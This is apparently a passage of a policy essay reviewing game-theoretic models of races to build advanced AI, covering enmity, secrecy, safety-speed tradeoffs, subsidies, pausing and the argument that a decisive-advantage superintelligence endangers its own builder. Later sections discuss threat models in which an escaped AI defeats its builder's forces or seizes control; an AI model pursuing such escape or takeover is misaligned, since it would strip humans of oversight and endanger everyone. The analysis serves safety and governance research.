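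Private information is thus dangerous when the winner is weak, and public information is dangerous when the second team is close. Both situations become less likely as µ grows, but the first does so faster. The winner is weak only if all n teams are weak, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. The second team is close if just the top two teams have similar capability, and that probability falls in proportion to 1/µ. Public information is therefore riskier when capability matters a lot.

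When µ and enmity are both low, public information can be safer than private. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and µ at 1, the risk is 41.7% if capabilities are public and 55.6% if they are private. At that enmity, private information becomes safer once µ exceeds about 1.67. Having no information is never worse than either. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share what they know where capability and enmity are low and keep it secret where they are high, though they warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

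This advice is one of the model's least secure results, because it assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call this a strong assumption and find that public information is safer than private once luck plays a large enough part. Where firms can pause, hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep holding back, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

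The model also leaves out false information, which matters greatly to a builder arming against a rival it cannot observe. Assuming an enmity of 1, a leader with a real advantage of 0.5 that believes its advantage is only 0.1 will choose a safety level of 0.1 instead of 0.5. It accepts a 90% risk when a 50% risk would have been enough to beat its competitor. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. A leader that overestimates its advantage takes more precautions, but it may then lose to a less careful rival.

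### When teams misjudge the danger

Teams in the model know exactly how much risk each skipped precaution adds, but real developers do not, and their mistakes raise the risk even if their estimates are right on average. Suppose three equally capable teams all aim for a safety level of 80% but misjudge their precautions, so that the true levels are 70%, 80% and 90%. The team with the fewest real precautions wins because it is the fastest, and the probability of disaster is 30%, not the 20% that all three teams expected.

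Developers may also disagree about whose AI is dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) allows for this with players who hold different beliefs about the risk, or who face different risks because some have invested more in safety research. A team that thinks its own system is much safer than its rival's has a reason besides enmity to finish first. If both teams think this, both will hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

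Governments may give the danger too little weight even if they estimate it correctly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and misalignment as a prospective one. It defines a state's security as the state's own capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient. The formula has no term for a disaster, so states reduce alignment work towards the minimum that is viable. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model are more prudent, because they count a disaster as the worst outcome and never accept more risk than they need to stay in front. A government that judged its security by the 2026 formula would cut its precautions even with a comfortable lead.

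### More teams and riskier technologies

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 41.7% to 67.2% when capabilities are public. With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The average gap between them is µ/(*n* + 1), which is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five.

When teams know nothing, adding teams raises the risk for another reason. Each of five teams expects to win only one time in five, so it will probably never face the consequences of its own shortcuts. But a shortcut improves its chance of winning as much as it would in a two-team race. The risk therefore rises from zero with two teams to 60% with five.

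Adding teams can lower the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 10 and enmity is 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the most capable of five teams is less likely to be weak than the most capable of two. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 9.7% with two teams to 21.9% with five.

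Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which for states could mean allies pooling their projects. The benefit is greatest if the merged project also gains a clear lead over whoever remains outside. The model omits this effect because it draws every team's capability from the same range. A merger that brings a lagging alliance level with the leader would reduce the number of teams but make the race closer.

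The maximum capability µ depends on the technology. Skill and resources decide the race when µ is high, but a team can gain more by skipping precautions when it is low. For two teams with public capabilities and an enmity of 1, the risk is 83.3% when µ is 0.5, 41.7% when it is 2 and 9.7% when it is 10. As µ approaches zero, the teams become practically identical and take no precautions.

No one can do much about µ once a technology exists, so Armstrong and colleagues propose directing research early on towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Risk-taking brings less advantage with a defensive system that needs months of specialised engineering than with one that a team could deploy tomorrow by switching off its safeguards.

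### Enmity in a race for defence

A commercial laboratory that loses a race may lose money but still benefit from a competitor's invention. A state usually builds a defensive AI because it considers a rival's success intolerable. If it considers that success as bad as a disaster, as the U.S. government does in Katzke and Futerman's example, its enmity is 1, the most dangerous value the model allows.

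Such a state needs a lead of more than 0.9 to keep the risk below 10%. In the model, it is therefore not irrational for officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Given their enmity and a close rival, they could reduce the risk only by letting the rival win. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration already cites the danger of losing ground as an argument against regulation.

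An enmity of 1 may not be justified. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers. If it would not, losing is less bad than advocates of racing think. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk in a two-team race from 41.7% to 22.9% when µ is 2 and capabilities are public. If extinction was about 33,000 times as bad as Nazi rule, as Compton's supposed cut-off implies, enmity towards Germany was about 0.00003, and almost any lead would have been enough for complete safety.

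Armstrong and colleagues give all the teams the same enmity. If enmity differs between teams and capabilities are public, only the second team's enmity limits how cautious the leader can be, because the second team decides whether to undercut the leader on safety. A state that is ahead therefore gains little safety from thinking better of its rival, but a lot from making its rival less afraid. With a lead of 0.3, it faces a 70% risk of disaster if the rival considers the leader's success as bad as a disaster. If it convinces the rival that it will not touch the rival's nuclear deterrent, and the rival's enmity falls to 0.5, the risk falls to 40%. A builder that announces that it is seeking dominance makes its own project more dangerous by raising its rival's enmity.

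*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models technology races between states, also finds that when the competitors are only moderately adversarial, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Some rivals may prefer a disaster to the other's victory. Their enmity would be above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out. If capabilities are public, this would not change the leader's safety level, because the second team already abandons every precaution at an enmity of 1. With less information, it would raise the risk. For two teams with a µ of 2, raising enmity from 1 to 1.5 would increase the risk from zero to 33.3% if they knew nothing, and from 33.3% to 46.7% if each knew its own capability. A team that preferred disaster might also sabotage the leader's AI, which would raise the risk even if capabilities were public.

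Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. Bova and colleagues examine the Windfall Clause, under which AI developers promise to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad, because the winner keeps less and the losers value some of what it gives away. Suppose that two firms with an enmity of 1 each pledge half their winnings, and value donated money 60% as much as money they keep. They will behave as if their enmity were 0.625, and with a µ of 2 and public capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from 41.7% to 28%. If they pledge everything, winning is no better than losing, so they choose complete safety.

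Such a pledge would be much harder for states to make. Bova and colleagues assume that the prize can be divided and handed over, as profits can, but a state cannot easily donate half of its ability to disable another's nuclear forces. A state with a decisive military advantage would also face no court to enforce its pledge, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that even a firm with a large enough windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

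### Staying out of the race

The model assumes that some team always builds the AI. A single team can in effect withdraw by insisting on complete safety and losing the race, but the teams cannot all stop, so the model includes no payoff for that outcome. This omission may make racing look more attractive than it is. *The Selfish Moratorium* considers states that can refrain from building superintelligence and that may expect losing control of it to harm them more than winning would benefit them. If the loss is large and likely enough, racing has a negative expected value, and a state that cares only about itself will prefer a moratorium.

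Suppose that, relative to today, a state would gain 1 from winning and lose 4 from a disaster, and that its enmity is 1. Building an AI with safety level *s* is then worth *s* − 4 × (1 − *s*), which is positive only if *s* is above 0.8. A leader in a two-team race can maintain this level only if its lead exceeds 0.8. With a smaller lead, both sides would be better off if neither built the AI.

Even so, both sides may keep building. If only one stops, the other can take all the time it needs, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model it can then reach complete safety and win without risk. Each side is therefore tempted to build alone, which puts the two in a prisoner's dilemma. If even an unhurried builder cannot get its safety level above 0.8, the temptation disappears and the game becomes a trust dilemma. So the prospects for a voluntary moratorium depend on how safe superintelligence can be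 made when nobody is racing, and Armstrong and colleagues simply assume it can be made perfectly safe.

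## What later race models change

Armstrong and colleagues also simplified their race by assuming that the team with the highest score always wins, that safety methods never improve, and that nobody can slow down halfway. Later authors have dropped these assumptions, usually one or two at a time. Competition still lowers safety in nearly all of their models, but some papers identify conditions under which it does not, and one tries to measure the damage.

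### Who bears the disaster

Disaster in the 2013 model is a shared hazard, a risk that falls on all competitors, whoever causes it.

In an evolutionary model by The Anh Han and co-authors (2021), developers copy whatever behaviour has brought the best results so far, and the risk falls only on the developer that skips its precautions. In the 2026 models described below, the risk is shared.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Two builders each choose to be careful or fast. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a disaster subtracts 1 from each victim's payoff. A careful system never fails. A fast one always finishes before a careful one but causes a disaster 30% of the time. If both builders choose the same pace, each is equally likely to finish first. If a disaster harms only the builder that caused it, the other can still finish and win. The table gives a builder's average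 payoff.

| Builder's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast, disaster harms only its cause | Rival is fast, disaster harms both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Fast | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

If each builder is harmed only by its own disasters, being careful is better whatever the rival does. If a disaster harms both builders, the same level of danger produces a trust dilemma, in which a builder that expects its rival to be fast does better by being fast too.

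Competition can lower safety even when each builder bears only its own disasters. If a fast system failed only 10% of the time, both builders would choose speed, and both would end up slightly worse off than if they had both been careful.

If disasters harm only whoever causes them, a builder that holds back avoids the risk completely. When the hazard is shared, it avoids only the risk from its own system and remains exposed to its rival's. It may even deploy a risky system early to stop a careless rival from deploying a worse one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, allows for this motive.

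Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's system can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. They find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter relative to the winner's. Safety is then a public good, because each state's precautions protect both states but slow only the state that takes them. Both states therefore take too few precautions.

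### When luck helps decide the winner

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state's score is still its capability minus its safety level, but a higher score only improves its odds of winning. The size of the improvement depends on the race's decisiveness, *m*. A lead of *k* multiplies a state's odds by e^(*mk*). When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning. When *m* is 0, each state has a 50% chance whatever its score, and as *m* grows without limit, the result approaches the 2013 model.

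Cutting safety precautions helps a state less when luck plays a larger part in who wins the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk falls as decisiveness (*m*) falls, both when states know nobody's capability and when they know only their own. As *m* approaches zero, states choose complete safety, because cutting precautions would add danger and give them hardly any advantage.

Luck also makes openness safer relative to secrecy. Openness is dangerous when rivals are nearly tied, because each is tempted to win by cutting safety slightly. That temptation fades quickly once a small lead no longer guarantees victory. Under secrecy, the danger comes from weak states that fear a stronger rival, and luck reduces it more slowly.

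In one worked example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information becomes safer than private once *m* falls below 6. The example favors openness because secrecy offers little safety advantage at these extreme values. Even with no luck in the model, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5% whether information is public or private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. A state that adapts a commercial AI model for defence is probably closer to the first case, where the 2013 warning about openness applies more strongly.

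The paper illustrates the model with Cold War missiles. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own intercontinental missiles. By 1961, when it learned its estimates were wrong, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Fear of a threat that barely existed had driven the programme, as secrecy does in the model. But the United States kept building after it knew the truth and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, which fits the model badly. The paper uses a single case for each combination of secrecy and closeness, chosen to illustrate the theory rather than to test it.

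### When better safety methods buy more risk

In the 2013 model, a team can become safer only by becoming slower. Stafford and colleagues instead model two states that learn about the technology over time. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

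This example reduces their model to a single decision. A state can deploy a powerful AI, which fails harmlessly 5% of the time, or a limited one, which fails harmlessly 50% of the time and causes a disaster 5% of the time. The rival wins after a harmless failure. The state's loss is 1 from a disaster and 0.3 from a rival's victory, given an enmity of 0.3.

The limited AI has an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20. If the powerful AI causes a disaster 25% of the time, its expected loss is 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.265. The state therefore deploys the limited AI, and the risk of disaster is 5%. If researchers then find a safety method that reduces the powerful AI's risk to 15%, its expected loss drops to 0.165. The state switches to it, and the risk of disaster triples from 5% to 15%.

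The choice makes sense for the state because its own expected loss falls from 0.20 to 0.165. It accepts more danger in return for a better chance of winning, but bystanders face that added danger with no share in the prize.

The table repeats the calculation for other risks and for a more hostile state.

| Disaster risk of the powerful AI | Risk accepted at enmity 0.3 | Risk accepted at enmity 0.6 |
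|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% (limited AI) | 5% (limited AI) |
| 25% | 5% (limited AI) | 25% (powerful AI) |
| 15% | 15% (powerful AI) | 15% (powerful AI) |
| 4% | 4% (powerful AI) | 4% (powerful AI) |

Stafford and colleagues call this effect risk compensation. It ends once a state uses the powerful version, and every improvement after that lowers the risk. Hostile states reach that point sooner. In the table, going from 25% to 15% makes the hostile state safer and the milder one more dangerous. Better safety methods are therefore more likely to help in a bitter race, where states have already accepted the worst option. In the full model, one state's switch to a more powerful version also puts pressure on the other to follow.

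The model also qualifies the idea that close races are the most dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard's weaker technology still has a reasonable chance of working, the laggard takes the risk of using it. Once it catches up, it can be more careful, and the shared risk falls. These results come from a preliminary draft and assume that the two states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium, though real states may settle on a worse one.

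### Cheaper compute

A government can also support a builder by paying for its compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of compute affects safety. In the model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Higher performance improves a developer's chance of winning but can make its system harder to keep safe.

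When developers are alike, a higher price makes the race safer only if

*θ* > *α*/*β*

Here *θ* measures how quickly safety falls as performance rises, *α* how well safety improves with compute, and *β* how well performance does. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, four times the compute doubles performance. Consider a developer with a 10% risk of disaster that quadruples its spending on both safety and performance. Its risk rises to 13.6% if *θ* is 1.5, because the higher performance reduces safety by more than the extra safety spending improves it, but falls to 7.3% if *θ* is 0.5. It is unclear which case is realistic, because researchers have studied how performance grows with compute far more than how safety does.

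A very large subsidy to one developer can make the risk as small as the government likes, because the developer's rivals can no longer compete and it can spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy may increase the risk. If safety and performance conflict strongly, helping a lagging developer catch up encourages both sides to sacrifice safety, and it is better to help the more productive developer.

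In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues tried, a subsidy for the developer that feared disaster more also made the race riskier. The less worried rival cut corners to keep up, and the subsidized developer could not make up for this by spending more on safety.

Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them. They also warn that the result for large subsidies may fail if developers value performance even without a competitor. This limitation is serious for defence, because a state that expects attacks from several directions wants a capable system whether or not anyone is racing it.

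A government could tax unsafe development instead. Jensen and colleagues report Han and co-authors' finding that subsidies for safe development and taxes on unsafe development can both reduce risk, but that only the taxes can suppress useful innovation if taken too far. A state in an international race has another reason to avoid these taxes, because they might slow its own developers more than its rival's.

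### Racing or pausing as safety improves

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can race or pause at any time. They face a safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, which rises steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may happen at any moment and end both firms' profits.

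At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate *β*. Profits grow at *α* − *β* if both firms race and at only *g*(*α* − *β*) if both keep pace with the threshold, but no disaster can occur if both keep pace. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to growth but brings a hazard *λ*, so both firms are better off keeping pace when *λ* exceeds the extra growth.

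If a firm is ahead of a rival that will race regardless, slowing to the threshold lets it avoid the hazard until the rival catches up. But it gives up (1 − *g*)*α* in growth, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. Racing by both firms therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds that higher amount.

| Effective hazard (*λ*) | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not permanent pacing from the threshold |
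| Between the two limits | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

The hazard may grow as firms move further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard.

If full-speed progress raises a firm's profit by 20% a year, a rival's progress lowers it by 10%, and safety advances at half of full speed, the two limits are 5% and 10% a year. At a constant hazard of 7%, with future profits discounted at 15% a year, each firm would be 20% better off if both kept to the threshold, but both race if each expects the other to.

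Below 5%, either firm can do better by racing forever than under permanent pacing, whatever its rival does. Proving that both will race all the time also requires that firms care little enough about the future, which in this example means discounting profits by at least 45% a year. More patient firms might find some other pattern, but they could not keep to the threshold permanently.

A hazard above 10% does not guarantee restraint either. If capability is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long that the leader prefers to continue. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to keep if the firms make it early.

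Fudenberg and Koh describe firms, but they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Military rivals often see one side's gain as the other's loss, which brings *β* close to *α*. If *β* in the example rises from 10% to 19%, the lower limit drops from 5% to 0.5%, while the upper limit stays at 10%. Restraint becomes possible at almost any level of danger because racing brings the two sides hardly any joint gain. A race is also possible, and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other.

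Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm's progress becomes visible only after a delay, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts. With the original numbers and a hazard of 7%, pacing remains an equilibrium if the delay is no longer than about 4.7 years. At 5.5%, the longest workable delay is only about one year. Delay makes no difference when the hazard is above the upper limit, where pacing is always an equilibrium, or below the lower limit, where it never is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay. The 2013 model implied that secrecy was better in dangerous races, but its teams could not respond to what they learned by slowing down together.

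Faster safety progress favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas Stafford and colleagues found that safety improvements can increase risk. The two results are compatible, because the effect depends on what the research improves. Research that raises the threshold lets firms go further without danger, so they gain less by exceeding it. But research that only makes exceeding the threshold less dangerous lowers *λ*, which makes racing more likely in Fudenberg and Koh's model too.

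### How large the effect might be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a new working paper by the economist Li Gan, tries to quantify the effect of racing. It models three laboratories during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each laboratory uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

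The risk has two parts. State hazard is the monthly danger of using a model of a given capability. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. A year of research at the 5% share lowers the hazards at every later level of capability to about 36% of what they would otherwise be.

A laboratory that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it is exposed to the state hazard at that level for longer. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole takeoff and defines the value of a month as the net reduction in this total from one more month of delay. A laboratory slows down until this value no longer exceeds what it would gain by finishing a month earlier.

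If a common rule sets the same speed for all three, finishing earlier brings only the ordinary benefit of getting money sooner, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A racing laboratory also improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. And by slowing down alone, it removes only a third of the hazard that a joint slowdown would remove. It will therefore accept another month of delay only if the value of that month is at least

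*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and *π* the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's numbers, this comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the requirement under a common rule.

| Case | Compute for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
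|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| One laboratory slows to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| All race but spend 25% on safety | 75% | 53.6% |

The common rule lengthens the takeoff from 18 to 69 months. It is extreme because it cuts capability research to less than 1/800 of its racing level. Governments might find it easier to accept a rule that delays the takeoff by at most a year, but that rule still leaves a 47% risk.

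The fourth row comes closest to a single builder's decision. In the race, each laboratory's system would by itself have a 37% chance of causing a catastrophe. But if one laboratory almost stops, the total risk falls by only 18 percentage points, from 75% to 57%, because its rivals slow down only a little. A builder that looked only at the danger of its own system would overestimate how much it could reduce the total risk by holding back.

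Requiring every laboratory to devote 25% of its compute to safety lowers the risk to 53.6%, but the laboratories also raise capability research to 75% of compute, the most the requirement allows. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. Racing also offsets part of the benefit of more productive safety research. If safety research produced knowledge 25% faster, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but racing laboratories speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

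Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits. In the model, the accord does not slow the race because it does not limit speed. If every laboratory published all its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common-rule pace. Gan does not consider that foreign rivals would receive the findings too, but a state building an AI for defence would have to.

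These figures are illustrative. Most of the important inputs come from a worked example published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The example assumes three companies, an 18-month takeoff and a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. In it, the probability falls to about 40% if independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. All of these numbers are judgements. Gan also sets the racing laboratories' research share at 50% in advance, then calculates how strongly they must want to win for that share to be an equilibrium. The model therefore cannot show that competition makes real laboratories hurry.

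If catastrophe at full speed is 25% likely instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, and the gain from coordination falls from 69 percentage points to 21. If the likelihood at full speed is below about 11.8%, the model cannot reproduce its starting point, because laboratories would use more than half their compute for research even without a prize to win. The researchers' median estimates of 5% and 10% are below this limit, but they concern AI in general, not a takeoff at full speed.

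The fit also fails if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, if state hazard makes up more than about 79% of the danger, or if the risk under the government cap is above about 49%. The race can continue even when the fit fails. If the desire to win stays the same and the takeoff lasts only 12 months, laboratories put 95% of their compute into research, the highest share possible. Whether time makes AI safer matters most. If laboratories learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

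More competitors make the race worse. Gan reports that Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn (2026) find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts the industry towards speed. In Gan's own model, where each newcomer brings its own compute, the risk is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan assumes that the number of laboratories does not change the industry's hazard at a given speed, so the increase comes entirely from laboratories racing harder. A state that starts its own defensive project may therefore add to the danger by making everyone else hurry, even if its own system never fails.

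## The argument that the reasons for building the system are reasons against it

Katzke and Futerman examine the prize that the race models take as given when predicting how competitors will behave. They ask what a superintelligence would have to be like for a race to make sense, and conclude that such a system would be exceptionally dangerous to whoever built it.

They argue that racing is worthwhile only if the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage. But a system able to defeat every army could also defeat its builder's, so losing control of it would be the worst possible loss. The system could provide such an advantage only if its capabilities rose very fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. A race would also draw researchers and computing power away from that work. They conclude that if the assumption behind the race is correct,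 the danger to the builder is both larger and more probable.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They adopt the assumption of a decisive advantage from advocates of racing, without defending it, to argue that it is a reason not to race. An advocate can avoid this argument by dropping the assumption, but then needs another reason to race.

### Whether defence needs a decisive advantage

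A state that only wants to avoid defeat needs parity with its rivals, or denial (the ability to make their attacks fail), rather than the power to defeat everyone else. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend something like this to the United States. The country would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

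James Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear powers may already have much of what they need to stop an advanced AI from disarming them. He imagines ways it might do so and looks for a countermeasure to each. If the AI could break into the networks that control the weapons, the state could isolate those networks. If it perfected missile defence, the state could hide small nuclear devices in the attacker's country beforehand, using the same routes as drug smugglers. A disarming strike would also have to work the first time, in conditions that nobody can rehearse. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five most urgent problems.

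These objections weaken the case for racing more than they weaken Katzke and Futerman's argument. If denial is enough, a state can build its defences without being first, so it has less reason to skip tests. It only has to avoid falling so far behind that a rival could disarm it.

Leaders may also believe in a decisive advantage that does not exist. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, whatever it can actually do. A false belief could start a race or provoke an attack just as a true one could. But a system that cannot defeat an army would do less damage if it escaped, so the builder's own system would be less dangerous even though the motive for racing would be just as strong.

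### Losing control of the strongest weapon

A superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, could act without anyone's order, and Katzke and Futerman regard this autonomy as a key part of its military value. They infer that a system strong enough to overwhelm the world's armies would leave its builder defenceless if it stopped obeying.

The inference is weaker if the advantage comes from weapons that people build to the AI's designs. Fearon notes that even a brilliant plan for drone swarms requires factories and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. An AI that depended on people for all this might win a war for its builder and still be unable to defeat the builder. But this protection disappears as the builder automates its factories and lets the AI command the weapons, and a state that needs weapons quickly has reason to do both.

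Advocates of building can also reply that a rival's uncontrolled system would be just as deadly as their own. If somebody is going to build superintelligence, it seems better for the more careful builder to do it first, but that depends on how hurrying affects both sides.

Suppose a careful state working at its own pace would run a 5% risk of losing control, its rival would run a 30% risk, and the careful state has a 30% chance of finishing first. The total risk is 22.5%. If the careful state hurries, its own risk rises to 15% and its chance of finishing first to 60%, and the total risk falls to 21%. But if the rival also cuts corners in response and its risk rises to 40%, the total rises to 25%, even if the careful state's chance of finishing first stays at 60%, and hurrying has made everyone less safe, including the careful state.

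In the inequality *p* × *L* > *r* × *T*, a decisive advantage raises both *L*, the loss if the builder's system escapes, and *T*, the loss if the rival succeeds. If a builder puts *p* at 2% and *r* at 10% and considers the two losses equal, the threat outweighs the risk from its own system by five to one, and would still do so if both losses were a thousand times larger. Building becomes the greater danger only if *p* exceeds *r*. A winner that could disarm its rival might also remove more of the threat, which would raise *r*. Katzke and Futerman's case therefore depends more on how much the race raises the chance of an escape than on how bad an escape would be.

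### How fast capabilities must rise

Katzke and Futerman argue in a footnote that a front-runner is less likely to gain a decisive advantage by steadily pulling away than by a sudden leap. They reason that the losing states would see the outcome long in advance and could spy on the project or attack it. Gradual advances also tend to spread across borders, so no single state would keep the benefits to itself.

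Neither reason rules out the slow path. When progress is gradual, there is no obvious moment to attack, and attacking a nuclear power is a desperate step at any time. Export controls on advanced chips might slow the spread of the technology, though Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a helpful way to picture the problem. They doubt that any single step in capability would bring dominance. A state might instead need to be at level 30, say, while its competitors were at level 15. The size of this gap depends on both the speed of progress and the leader's head start. If the rival is six months behind, the leader must climb 30 levels a year to open a gap of 15, and each level lasts about twelve days. If the rival is three years behind, five levels a year are enough, and each level lasts about ten weeks.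 (The levels are theirs, but the rates are an illustration.)

A leader with a long head start can gain an advantage through slow accumulation, but has little need to hurry. If the race is close, only a very fast rise can produce the advantage, as Katzke and Futerman say.

Twelve days is very little time to find and correct a system's faults. Katzke and Futerman add that methods of control may stop working when capability grows by orders of magnitude, so developers might have to invent new ones while capability is still rising. Advocates of speed hope that AI systems will do much of this research. If the systems sped up safety work as much as everything else, a short time might be enough.

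Much of the research meant to make racing safe may not help a developer that cannot pause, even if the research succeeds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the researcher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays below the highest level of capability the developer can handle. Safety research raises that limit, while evaluations warn the developer that it is about to cross it. If competition prevents the developer from pausing, the warning has little value, and neither do methods for supervising an AI system that work only up to a certain capability.

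The claim that a race moves resources from safety to speed holds for some kinds of safety work more than others. A weapon that ignores orders in battle is useless, so a racing state still has reason to fix faults that would lead to its defeat. It has less reason to look for faults that might appear only once the system is much more powerful, and those faults matter most for loss of control.

### Other ways for a winner to lose

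Controlling the system would not remove every danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four possible catastrophes besides a takeover by misaligned AI. Someone might use an obedient AI to seize power, or a rival might start a preventive war. A series of smaller disruptions might cause societies to collapse. People might also hand over more and more decisions to obedient systems, each for good competitive reasons, until they no longer controlled their institutions. If each of these five catastrophes, including takeover, had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 22.6%, and perfect alignment would reduce it only to 18.5%. The real risks may not be independent. For instance, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that evidence against a takeover may make misuse more likely.

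Laws, treaties and changes in public attitudes are the main protection against several of these dangers. Faster AI research does little to speed up these protections, and a race encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a racing state would find it very hard to avoid the risk of war. It could hope that its rivals had not realised what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and it would have no reason to race either. It could try to keep the project secret, but other states would notice the enormous data centres and the electricity they used. Its rivals might hold back from attacking because they still expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time for safety. Spying creates a further dilemma, because rivals who can steal the research will keep up, and rivals who cannot will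 have more reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues add the simplest danger, that a state may start a race and lose it. The state would then have provoked its rival into building the system it feared.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Whether two states can avoid such a race depends on what each would do if it knew the other was holding back. The usual argument for racing is that if we don't build it, they will. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* identifies this argument as a prisoner's dilemma and disputes it, while *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, describes the race itself as one. Katzke and Futerman instead treat the race as a trust dilemma, with the following payoffs for one of the two states.

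| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Katzke and Futerman's own table gives two numbers in each cell, and readers would normally take the first as the payoff of the player who chooses the row. On that reading, a state that holds back while its rival races gets 2 instead of 0, so holding back would be best whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma. But Katzke and Futerman write that a state should race if its rival does, which fits the numbers only if the first is the payoff of the player who chooses the column. The table above follows this second reading.

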